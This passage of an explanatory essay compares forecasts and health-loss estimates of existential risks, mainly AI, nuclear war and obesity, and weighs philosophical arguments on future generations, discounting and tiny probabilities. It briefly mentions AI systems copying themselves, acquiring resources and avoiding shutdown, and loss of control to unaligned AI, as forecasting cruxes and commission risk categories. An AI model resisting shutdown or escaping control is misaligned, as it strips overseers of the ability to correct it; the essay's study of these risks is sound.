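The largest reported change was in the forecasts of extinction from AI. The experts' forecast fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points halved, but the experts' figure was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger doubted that the arguments alone explained the change, because news about AI safety during those months could also have reassured the experts.

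The format probably didn't help. Some participants later complained about having to argue in written comments with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and one often waited more than a week for a reply. In one kind of exchange Karger described, an expert would cite Ord's estimates, a superforecaster would answer that a philosopher's opinion was not evidence, and neither had much else to offer the other.

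Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less flattering reason: people may look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no result will come in time to prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most convinced of AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

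In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with only 22 people and much closer discussion. Eleven were sceptics about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts worried about AI, recruited through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. By the end each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Even so, the sceptics' median probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 only rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's only fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public.

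The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said they would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. On average across both possible answers, resolving this question would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, because most of their disagreement was about things nobody will observe by 2030.

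The sceptics and the worried group disagreed less about where AI was heading than about how fast it would get there. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in human well-being within the next thousand years. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by about 2045, while the sceptics did not expect this until about 2450.

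These dates reflected different habits of thought. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Hearing the other side's case more often is unlikely to change either starting point. Several sceptics nevertheless thought their own figures uncomfortably high, and one remarked that for them "a 1% risk is a high risk", so a funder can't assume that someone who gives a low number wants the problem ignored.

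### How the short-run forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. The worst miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across the Olympiad and three standard tests of language models, superforecasters had given the outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

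The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better results on AI therefore don't show that they understand technology better in general or deserve more trust about 2100. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to be removing 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and the superforecasters expected 320,000, but the true figure was 10,000.

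Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than a typical individual's answers, which is a good reason to quote medians. But the more accurate participants did not hold consistently higher or lower views about the long-run risks, so these results give no basis for choosing between 0.38% and 3%.

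The misses on AI still matter because the superforecasters should, by their own reasoning, be more worried than they were in 2022 if AI is arriving sooner than they expected. Hadshar reports that those who answered a survey after the tournament had put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% during the tournament, but raised this to 1% when asked to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Experts gave 6% on the same assumption. That remaining gap is about whether very capable AI would kill everyone, and we can't resolve it by pointing to AI's gold medal in mathematics.

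### Newer estimates for AI

Later surveys often use different definitions, so their figures are easy to misread. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers. Their median answer was a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, though one wording of the question produced 10%.

The highest recent figures come from MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of 272 experts. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current trends continued. The tournament's AI experts had given only 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030, but the new survey used a far lower threshold, so the roughly thirtyfold difference doesn't show that experts became that much more worried. The researchers' summary, *Prioritizing risks from AI*, defines a catastrophe as more than a million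 deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable but less tangible harm. A wave of fraud or cyberattacks could cause $100 billion in losses without killing anyone. The survey is therefore useful for ranking the harms of AI against each other, but it provides very little evidence about the risk of extinction.

Many of the risk estimates depend on forecasts of AI progress, which are also uncertain. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected such forecasts from experts. About half of the variation in the answers came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The great majority of the forecasts predicted much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies did when they warned that superintelligence was close. The panel may have underestimated AI progress, as the tournament's forecasters did with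 the Olympiad.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on any of these figures. They say that a government owes people a justification for restricting what they may do, and that a forecaster can provide one in only three ways.

A forecaster could estimate a probability by counting similar events, as an insurer does with car accidents. People have compared extinction from AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The forecaster could instead calculate the probability from a tested theory. That works for asteroids, but nobody has such a theory for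 AI.

That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster might defend by pointing to a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor show with some arithmetic why a record can't settle the matter for very small probabilities. Imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only about one event in a hundred. Under a common scoring rule, the second forecaster loses roughly 0.01 points on each of those. Averaged over all forecasts, the difference is about

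0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 points.

Luck has a much larger effect. Over N forecasts it shifts the average score by about √(0.1 ÷ N), which falls to 0.0001 only when N reaches 10 million. Telling the two forecasters apart with 95% confidence takes about 100 million forecasts, and 38 of the tournament's questions have resolved. A forecaster could therefore overstate every one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold and still have an excellent record.

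An experiment with the general public, which Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris, shows how large such errors can be. Several hundred people recruited online gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100, between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates. The researchers then showed the same people the odds of some very unlikely events and asked again, and the median fell to 1 in 30 million. Some people seem to have picked the lowest number offered, so the second answer is no more trustworthy than the first. Superforecasters and experts are more used to small probabilities and might well change their answers less, but as of 2024 Karger's team had not yet tested them.

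Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it. They leave aside reasons why the figures might be too low, arguing that advocates use high estimates to justify restrictions and so must defend those estimates. That is reasonable when deciding whether to ban something, but a ministry dividing a budget among threats needs to know about errors in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend trusting forecasting experts over AI experts if one must choose, but the tournament's results have since weakened the case for that.

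Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, replies that people who refuse to give a probability usually express one in words. Calling a risk "negligible" is a forecast, though a vaguer one than a number, and so is Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI would make existential risk worse. Hickman, who had moved from the institute that ran the tournament to the forecasting website Metaculus, is partly defending the profession, but the point still holds. Governments have to divide their resources among asteroids, climate change and AI, and a government that spends nothing on preventing AI takeover is acting as though the danger were tiny or the work useless.

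Hickman's best example of a useful forecast is less convincing. In December 2021, Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 45% in late January and to 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. Newspapers were publishing contradictory reports at the time, so a single number updated with the news was valuable. But the question was settled within months, the probability was well above zero, and forecasters could draw on many earlier wars. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts can work under these conditions.

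Hickman is right that nobody can set priorities without some view of how probable each risk is, but that doesn't make the available numbers more accurate. A minister choosing between 1% and 0.01% for the probability of AI takeover has no forecasting record or tested model to justify the choice, although it changes the expected loss a hundredfold.

### Whether the order is sturdier than the numbers

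Forecasters can rank risks without knowing the probability of each, as long as they know which are larger. There is some reason to hope that they can judge this. Tournament participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for germs and nuclear weapons. Part of their disagreement therefore seems to be about how fragile the world is in general, which matters less when comparing one person's estimates with each other.

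For extinction by 2100, AI still ranks above nuclear war. The superforecasters' probability for AI is about 5 times their probability for nuclear war. The experts' ratio is about 6, but it compares AI specialists' estimate for AI with nuclear specialists' estimate for nuclear war, and each group may exaggerate the risk it studies. In Ord's table the ratio is 100. Asteroids and other natural dangers rank far below both AI and nuclear war in all three sources.

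The order is much less stable if the measure or the date changes. These are the superforecasters' medians for the two risks.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from nuclear war | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

A ministry planning only as far as 2030 would rank nuclear war first for both catastrophe and extinction. If it planned to 2100, it would still rank nuclear war first for catastrophe, but AI first for extinction. The forecasts date from 2022, before AI progress surprised the forecasters, so the AI figures for 2030 are the most likely to be out of date.

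The sources disagree about where engineered pandemics rank. Ord rated them about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought them about one-seventh as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Some of the difference arises because Ord counted permanent collapse as well as extinction. The tournament's figure is also weaker than its others, because the organisers asked about engineered pandemics only in a single survey afterwards, without any debate. The funders had worried that discussing engineered germs might spread dangerous ideas. Even so, the two comparisons differ by a factor of about 250. Only Ord's table places climate change level with nuclear war, since Hadshar's comparison of the tournament's estimates with Ord's leaves climate change out.

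The participants agreed more about how to divide resources than about probabilities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as one caused by AI. When the superforecasters were asked after the tournament to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world with no existing spending on these risks, they ranked nuclear war first and AI second. Hadshar's explanation is that they thought nuclear war deserved more money in total but that AI was more underfunded.

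## Counting the harm: deaths, healthy years and future generations

Probability is only half of an expected loss. The other half is the harm, which the 2022 tournament measured crudely, by asking whether a tenth of humanity or nearly all of it would die. A count of deaths treats a pandemic among the very old like a famine among children, and it leaves out illnesses that ruin lives without ending them. Health economists therefore use the disability-adjusted life-year, or DALY, which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. For each person,

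DALYs = years lost to early death + (years lived with an illness × its severity),

where severity runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Someone who lives for ten years with a condition rated 0.2 and then dies thirty years early has lost 32 healthy years. Depression hardly registers in a count of deaths but is a large problem in a count of healthy years.

### The Lancet Commission's list

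In October 2026 the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health used DALYs to compare obesity with nuclear war. (A different Lancet group made the pandemic estimates of 23% and 48%.) The commission's chairs were Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the University of Washington's Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. According to Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026), the commission examined hundreds of possible threats in 204 countries and territories. It kept 17 that were very large and that governments, funders or companies could realistically act on.

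The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* gives the measure's full name as "cumulative expected amenable" DALYs from 2025 to 2100. "Amenable" means that policy could prevent the loss. For each threat, the commission modelled a plausible best future and a plausible worst one, then calculated the difference in healthy years between them. For climate change, warming is about 1.8°C in the best future and 4.4°C in the worst.

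The commission arranged the results as a pyramid. The top level contains two threats that might cause human extinction by 2100, malicious AI and nuclear conflict. The middle level contains 15 "major catastrophic threats", each expected to cause more than a billion DALYs by 2100, and the base contains the many smaller causes of ill health.

| Threat | Avoidable loss, 2025 to 2100 (billions of DALYs) |
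|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 |
| Income inequality | 13.8 |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 |
| Climate change | 1.89 |
| Collapse of international health aid | up to 1.5 |

The last figure comes from Die Welt's *Человечество исчезнет к 2100-му году. Нас поджидают 17 фатальных угроз* (2026), a German article in Russian translation. COVID-19 caused the loss of about 0.5 billion healthy years, so the avoidable loss from obesity is about 46 times as large. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that all disease and injury together would cause 246 billion DALYs by 2100 in the commission's baseline forecast.

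The estimates for separate threats can't be added up, because they overlap. If obesity raises someone's blood pressure and a stroke follows, the same lost years can count more than once. A threat's rank also depends on how broadly the commission defined it. "Obesity" includes poor diet and lack of exercise, and might not have come first if the commission had listed those separately.

The choice of worst-case future matters just as much. Warming of 4.4°C is roughly what the IPCC expects from very high emissions, the kind of scenario that Burgess and colleagues think researchers overuse. A milder worst case would lower the 1.89 billion figure. But Europa Press reports that the estimate covers only direct harms researchers can now measure, such as heat and air pollution, and leaves out drought and displacement. Climate change therefore ranks low partly because of what the commission was able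 to model.

As Dockrill explains, the education figure counts two ways that schooling reduces the burden of disease, by making people healthier and by slowing population growth. A person who is never born cannot lose a healthy year, so this measure oddly treats a smaller population as an improvement. This matters little when comparing obesity with air pollution but a great deal when one of the threats is extinction.

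### Why malicious AI and nuclear war stand apart

Most of the 17 threats are already harming people, so the commission could project their harm from health records, but it had no such records for extinction. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) takes its probabilities of extinction from AI from the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave about 0.4% and AI specialists about 3%. The figure of 10.4 billion for AI looks precise, but it therefore rests on much weaker evidence than the 23.1 billion for obesity.

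The "malicious AI" category is also broader than its label. It covers people who use AI to build biological weapons or bring down financial systems, but *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) quotes a passage of the commission's report that adds "loss of control through the emergence of agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence". The 10.4 billion therefore includes AI takeover, though the published total doesn't separate it from deliberate misuse.

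For nuclear conflict, the outcomes range from no deaths, if no war happens, to a famine that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The commission estimates that preventive measures could avert about 133 million deaths, allowing for the probability of war. A 4% chance of a war that kills 3.3 billion people would give the same average. By comparison, Cribb reports a forecast of 81 million deaths in conventional wars by 2100. The nuclear estimate works out at about 70 DALYs per death, which is more years than most people have left to live, so some of the DALYs probably come from hunger and illness among survivors.

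The commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because it thought they were too unlikely to cause extinction before 2100. This is clearly right for asteroids, since the chance of a large impact in a century is about 1 in 115,000. Even assuming an impact would kill everyone, the expected loss is only about 3 million healthy years.

Supervolcanoes are a closer case. If one erupts every 15,000 years on average, the chance of an eruption by 2100 is about 0.5%, slightly higher than the superforecasters' figure for extinction from AI. But an eruption would have to kill about 5 billion people for the expected loss to reach a billion healthy years, and humans survived the eruption of Toba. The better reason for leaving supervolcanoes out is that nobody knows how to stop an eruption, so little of the loss is amenable to action.

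Mirror life is harder to dismiss. Mirror organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. Nobody has made one yet, and the commission judged it too early to put numbers on the danger, as Murray also explained in *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS. An AI takeover hasn't happened either, but the commission had forecasts for AI, so a threat's place on the list depended partly on whether someone had already asked forecasters about it.

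### Turning a chance of extinction into healthy years

A rough calculation, which is not the commission's, shows what these probabilities mean in DALYs. About 8 billion people are alive, and if each has some 40 healthy years left, extinction today would cost

8 billion × 40 = 320 billion healthy years.

The expected loss is then

- 0.4% × 320 billion = 1.3 billion at the superforecasters' probability
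- 3% × 320 billion = 9.6 billion at the AI specialists' probability

On the commission's list, 1.3 billion would rank just below the collapse of health aid, and 9.6 billion would rank between nuclear conflict and malicious AI, but neither comes near obesity. These rankings don't depend much on the assumption that the average person has 40 years left. Researchers usually calculate DALYs against a life expectancy in the high eighties, which would leave the average person about 55 years. The lower figure would then rise to 1.8 billion, still below climate change, and the higher one to 13 billion, still below income inequality.

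However, an expected loss includes harm that nobody can prevent, whereas an amenable loss is only the gap between a good future and a bad one. The 9.6 billion would be an amenable loss only if good policy could reduce the risk from 3% to zero and bad policy would leave it at 3%. If good policy could only halve the risk, the amenable loss would be 4.8 billion. If bad policy would also double the risk, the range would be 1.5% to 6% and the amenable loss would be 14.4 billion. The commission's 10.4 billion is close to the 9.6 billion, but the commission didn't necessarily use the specialists' 3%, since its estimate also has to cover AI disasters that leave most people alive.

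Both calculations also count only the people who die and leave out the children they would have had. In a literal DALY count, early extinction would even get credit for preventing most of the 246 billion DALYs of illness expected by 2100. Nobody on the commission believes this, but it follows from using a measure of ill health to value the existence of the species.

### When future people count

The philosopher Derek Parfit put the question in its best-known form at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. The last is the worst, and Parfit asked which step is bigger, from peace to 99% or from 99% to 100%. He expected most people to choose the first. Measured in healthy years, they would be right, because the first step removes about 317 billion and the second only 3 billion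 more.

Parfit thought the step from 99% of people dying to 100% was much bigger than the step from none to 99%. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth could stay habitable for another billion. The surviving 1% would be 80 million people, roughly as many as were alive three thousand years ago, and their descendants could rebuild. If nobody survives, that future is lost too. The argument assumes that the survivors would recover.

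Psychologists have since tested Parfit's guess about public opinion. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber put versions of the comparison to about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. Most did not find extinction uniquely bad. More did when prompted to think about long-term consequences, and most did if survival would have led to an extremely good future. People who rank near-extinction and extinction close together may therefore be thinking about the deaths, without having considered and rejected the claims of future generations.

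Bostrom turned Parfit's point into arithmetic in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and each lives for a century, the future contains

10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶ lives.

Reducing the chance of losing that future by a millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom regarded this as a low estimate because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds. By this measure, every other threat on the commission's list looks negligible unless it also raises the chance of extinction. The argument assumes that future lives will on the whole be worth living and that creating a good life is as valuable as saving one. It also assumes that humanity would survive for most of the billion years after avoiding one disaster.

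### Thorstad's replies

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the last of these assumptions in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). People who want more work on existential risk often say both that the risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Thorstad shows that the first claim tends to undermine the second.

Let v be the value of one century of human life, and r the chance that an existential catastrophe happens in any given century. In the simplest model both stay the same for ever, and only a century that humanity gets through adds value. The expected value of the future is then

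v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r.

If Ord's estimate of one in six held for every century, the total would be 5v, because humanity could expect to survive only about five more centuries, far fewer than Bostrom's 10 million.

Now suppose that people manage to cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later centuries as dangerous as before. The chance of getting through this century rises by f × r. Getting through it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r) ÷ r for everything after, which adds up to v ÷ r. The gain is therefore

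f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v.

The r cancels out, so cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk was 20% or 0.2%, and removing it completely is worth only one century. In a more dangerous world there is more risk to remove, but humanity is also less likely to survive long enough to benefit.

In this model, with a 20% risk in every century and a billion lives per century, Bostrom's reduction of 1 in 100 million in this century's risk saves about 50 lives on average, instead of 100 million.

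One response is that later centuries will be better than this one, with more people or richer lives. Thorstad finds that this makes reducing risk more worthwhile, but that the value is still not astronomical. Suppose the risk is 20% per century and people cut this century's risk by a tenth. If every century has the same value, v, the gain is 0.1v. If the first century is worth v, the second twice as much, the third three times as much and so on, the gain is 0.5v. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the gain is 4.5v.

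A large and early fall in the risk would rescue the argument. If the risk dropped from 20% to 0.1% per century right after this century, the same cut would be worth 20 centuries. If the drop came after ten centuries, the cut would be worth less than three, and if it came after fifty, the value would be back to about a tenth of a century. Thorstad doubts that economic growth or settling other planets would reduce the risk soon enough or far enough.

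The main disagreement is over whether the present danger is temporary, as Ord and others think. Their view is easier to accept for AI than for engineered germs. Humanity might go through the transition to superhuman AI only once, and afterwards be either safe or extinct. But the knowledge of how to make a deadly germ will still exist in later centuries.

In a later paper, *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad criticises calculations that start from the total existential risk over humanity's whole future. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk would have to stay below about 2 in a million per century for all 10 million centuries. No one alive today can ensure that, because it depends on every later generation.

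The same paper questions the assumption that there will be as many people as the Earth can support. Cribb reports that the commission expects the world's population to peak at 9.5 billion in 2064. If women had about 1.5 children each after that, every generation would be roughly 30% smaller than the last, and all later generations together would contain only a little over twice as many people as the generation at the peak. A future of 10¹⁶ lives would therefore require birth rates to recover, which they may well do.

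Thorstad's formula still assigns considerable value to reducing extinction risk. A century of life for 8 billion people is 800 billion years, and the superforecasters attributed roughly two-fifths of their total extinction risk to AI. Removing that share would be worth about 300 billion years, or 13 times the commission's figure for obesity, even if later centuries stayed just as dangerous. Thorstad's argument refutes the claim that the smallest reduction in extinction risk outweighs everything else, but extinction remains a bigger concern than an ordinary health problem for anyone who counts future people equally.

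### Person-affecting views and discounting

Some philosophers deny that people who may never exist should count in this way. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. Jan Narveson summarized the idea in 1973 as being "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Extinction would still be terrible on this view because it would kill 8 billion people, and some cost-benefit cases for preventing it count only those deaths. But the absence of later generations would not make it worse. If everyone freely decided to have no children, the resulting extinction might not wrong anyone.

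Parfit's main objection to person-affecting views is that policies affect who is born. Any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two everyone alive is someone who would not have existed without it. If a government lets the climate warm, the people who suffer in 2200 would not have been born under a different policy, so on a strict person-affecting view the government has not harmed them. Anyone who uses such a view to disregard the people whose births extinction would prevent therefore has to explain why future victims of climate change count. One could say that people who will exist deserve protection, whoever they turn out to be, while nobody has a claim to be brought into existence. Many people find that plausible, but it no longer rests on harm to particular individuals.

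Extinction could also be bad for the living in ways that DALYs do not measure. In *Death and the Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler argued that much of what people care about, such as medical research, would lose its point if they knew nobody would come after them. This gives even someone with a strict person-affecting view some reason to value humanity's future, but that reason does not grow with the number of future lives.

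Discounting reduces the weight of a benefit by a fixed percentage for each year of delay, which is a compromise between ignoring future people and counting them fully. Economists have good reasons to discount money, since people in the future will probably be richer, but the dispute here is about discounting well-being. The Global Burden of Disease study, the main source of DALY estimates, discounted future healthy years by 3% a year but stopped with its 2010 edition. Parfit thought the date of a death had no moral importance in itself. At 5% a year, one death now outweighs a billion deaths in 500 years, which is very hard to defend to the people alive then.

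Even much lower rates make a large difference. At a constant rate d, the whole future is worth 1 ÷ d present years. The economist William Nordhaus has used 1.5% in work on climate change, which makes the future worth about 67 years. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used 0.1%, which makes it worth 1,000 years. Stern's rate stood for the chance each year that humanity would die out, not for a view that later people matter less, so it plays the same role as the r in Thorstad's formula.

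### How the order changes

The table shows the expected loss from extinction this century under each way of counting. The calculation is again rough. It assumes a constant population of 8 billion and treats the disaster as if it happened now.

| Whose years count | AI, superforecasters (0.38%) | AI, specialists (3%) | Nuclear war, superforecasters (0.074%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living people only | 1.2 billion | 10 billion | 0.2 billion |
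| Everyone, discounted at 1.5% a year | 2 billion | 16 billion | 0.4 billion |
| Everyone, discounted at 0.1% a year | 30 billion | 240 billion | 6 billion |
| Everyone, if the same total risk returns every century | 300 billion | 400 billion | 60 billion |
| Everyone, if total risk falls to 1 in 1,000 per century after this one | 3,000 billion | 24,000 billion | 600 billion |

Obesity, at 23.1 billion, ranks above extinction from AI if only living people count or if the discount rate is 1.5%. At a discount rate of 0.1%, AI extinction ranks above obesity, even on the superforecasters' estimate. Nuclear extinction ranks above obesity only if there is no discounting. The extinction figures are total expected losses, while the obesity figure includes only the losses that policy could prevent. If policy could remove only a tenth of the risk from AI, the preventable loss from AI at a 0.1% discount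 rate would be about equal to that from obesity on the specialists' estimate and far below it on the superforecasters'.

The specialists' estimate of the risk from AI is eight times the superforecasters', but if the same risk returns every century, their estimate produces a loss only a third larger. This is because the specialists also thought the total risk was higher, at 6% against 1%, so they should expect fewer future centuries. The size of the loss then depends more on how long the danger lasts than on which group of forecasters was right.

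Whether AI or nuclear war ranks higher depends on catastrophes that stop short of extinction, which the superforecasters think nuclear war is more likely to cause. If each one killed 10% of humanity, the minimum to count as a catastrophe, the expected loss among living people would be about 1.8 billion healthy years for AI and 1.5 billion for nuclear war, including the risk of extinction. If each killed 30%, the loss would be 2.9 billion for AI and 4 billion for nuclear war. The losses are equal at about 14%, and simulations of a war between the United States and Russia predict far more deaths than that. A ministry that trusts the superforecasters and counts only the living therefore has good reason to rank nuclear war above AI, but one that gives full weight to future generations would put AI first.

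Climate change is near the bottom of the commission's list, but the list only covers risks up to 2100. *Nuclear war and the malicious use of artificial intelligence* (Mouzo, 2026) reports the commission's warning that climate change could threaten humanity with extinction in later centuries. At a 1.5% discount rate, a disaster in 2300 would count for about a sixtieth as much as the same disaster today. Without discounting, it would count in full, but Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 covers only the next hundred years, so it isn't enough to determine where climate change should rank.

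## Acting on weak evidence

An expected-loss calculation gives a poorly supported probability the same weight as a well-supported one. It treats the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI the same way as an asteroid estimate based on telescope surveys. This matters most when the possible harm is enormous, because a very doubtful probability can then decide the ranking.

### Pascal's mugging

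Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem in 2009 with a story about the philosopher Blaise Pascal. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal’s Mugging*, continues the story and gives the numbers. A man in a dark alley claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the man is telling the truth at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so the expected gain is

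10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 days.

Pascal values the wallet at only one day of happy life, so he hands it over. If he had been more suspicious, the mugger could have promised more.

Most people think Pascal made a mistake, but it is hard to say what it was. The principle behind his choice is called fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines it roughly as the claim that, for any sure gain v and any nonzero probability ε, however small, some gain V is large enough that a chance ε of getting V is better than getting v for certain. Anyone who ranks options by expected value and sets no limit on how valuable an outcome can be has to agree, since ε × V is greater than v whenever V is greater than v ÷ ε.

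In Wilkinson's own example, a donor can spend $2,000 on mosquito nets, which would certainly save one life, or on research into running happy minds on positronium, a form of matter that should be common in the far future. The research will almost certainly fail, but success might allow infinitely many good lives. A fanatic would choose the research even if its chance of success were 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ and the nets would save a billion people.

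### Why fanaticism is hard to reject

Wilkinson shares the intuition that this is absurd, but defends fanaticism because the alternatives seem worse. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why with a story about a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. That trade seems excellent, and so does the next, for a 99.8% chance of 100 years. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by a thousandth of its value. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of giving 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and the person dies that night.

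Beckstead and Thomas call someone who accepts every swap reckless, which is nearly the same as being a fanatic. Someone who refuses must think that one of the swaps was bad, even though it offered vastly more at almost the same odds, a view they call timid. The only other option is to accept that a series of improvements can leave a person worse off than before, which means giving up the assumption that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

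Timidity has strange consequences even when no probability is tiny. Suppose a rescue machine has a 10% chance of starting, and saves 1,000 people if it does. A timid theory might hold that this is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people. Suppose engineers then change the machine so that, when it starts, it saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people 1% of the time. That is surely better. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After a thousand such changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, the final machine is better than the first, and the timid theory is wrong.

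On the most natural timid theory, value has an upper limit, so further good things count for less as the total approaches it. But the value of ending extreme poverty would then depend on how many good lives people had already lived in remote galaxies. Wilkinson similarly objects that the lives of ancient Egyptians should have no bearing on which charity is better today.

One problem with reckless theories, Beckstead and Thomas show, is that they rank any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above any finite good. A ministry following such a theory might have to choose between funding vaccines and funding telescopes by asking which was more likely to lead to eternal life.

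Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies that some of the arguments for fanaticism defeat only the less plausible moderate views, while others raise problems that fanatics face too. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, also takes a middle position. He holds that a rational person may give tiny probabilities a lot of weight or fairly little, but may not take either policy to its extreme. If that is right, a funder can rationally decline a very long shot even when it has the highest expected value.

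### Ignoring very small probabilities

In 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating any probability below some threshold as zero, and some philosophers still defend the idea. It would justify refusing the mugger in the Pascal's mugging thought experiment. People do something similar when they cross a road without thinking about meteorites.

The main difficulty is that the probability of an outcome depends on how finely one describes it. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a 50% chance of ten more years of happy life, which is far above any reasonable threshold. But those ten years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability, and a rule that ignored every one of them would make the offer worthless. Similarly, a government that ignored every risk of disaster below 1 in 10,000 would ignore a thousand separate risks of 1 in 20,000 each, although the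 chance that at least one of them happens is about 5%.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which ignores the most extreme results at both ends of the range instead of ignoring outcomes one by one. This avoids the problem of description, but they find that it leads to an especially implausible form of timidity. It would also be an odd rule for a ministry responsible for catastrophes, which exists to deal with the extreme bad end of the range.

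### Whether the charge fits

Pascal's mugging is a poor description of the danger of extinction, though critics sometimes compare work on extinction to it. The superforecasters put the risk from AI at 0.38%, and the specialists put it at 3%. Both estimates may be badly wrong, but neither is tiny, and people buy insurance against much less likely events.

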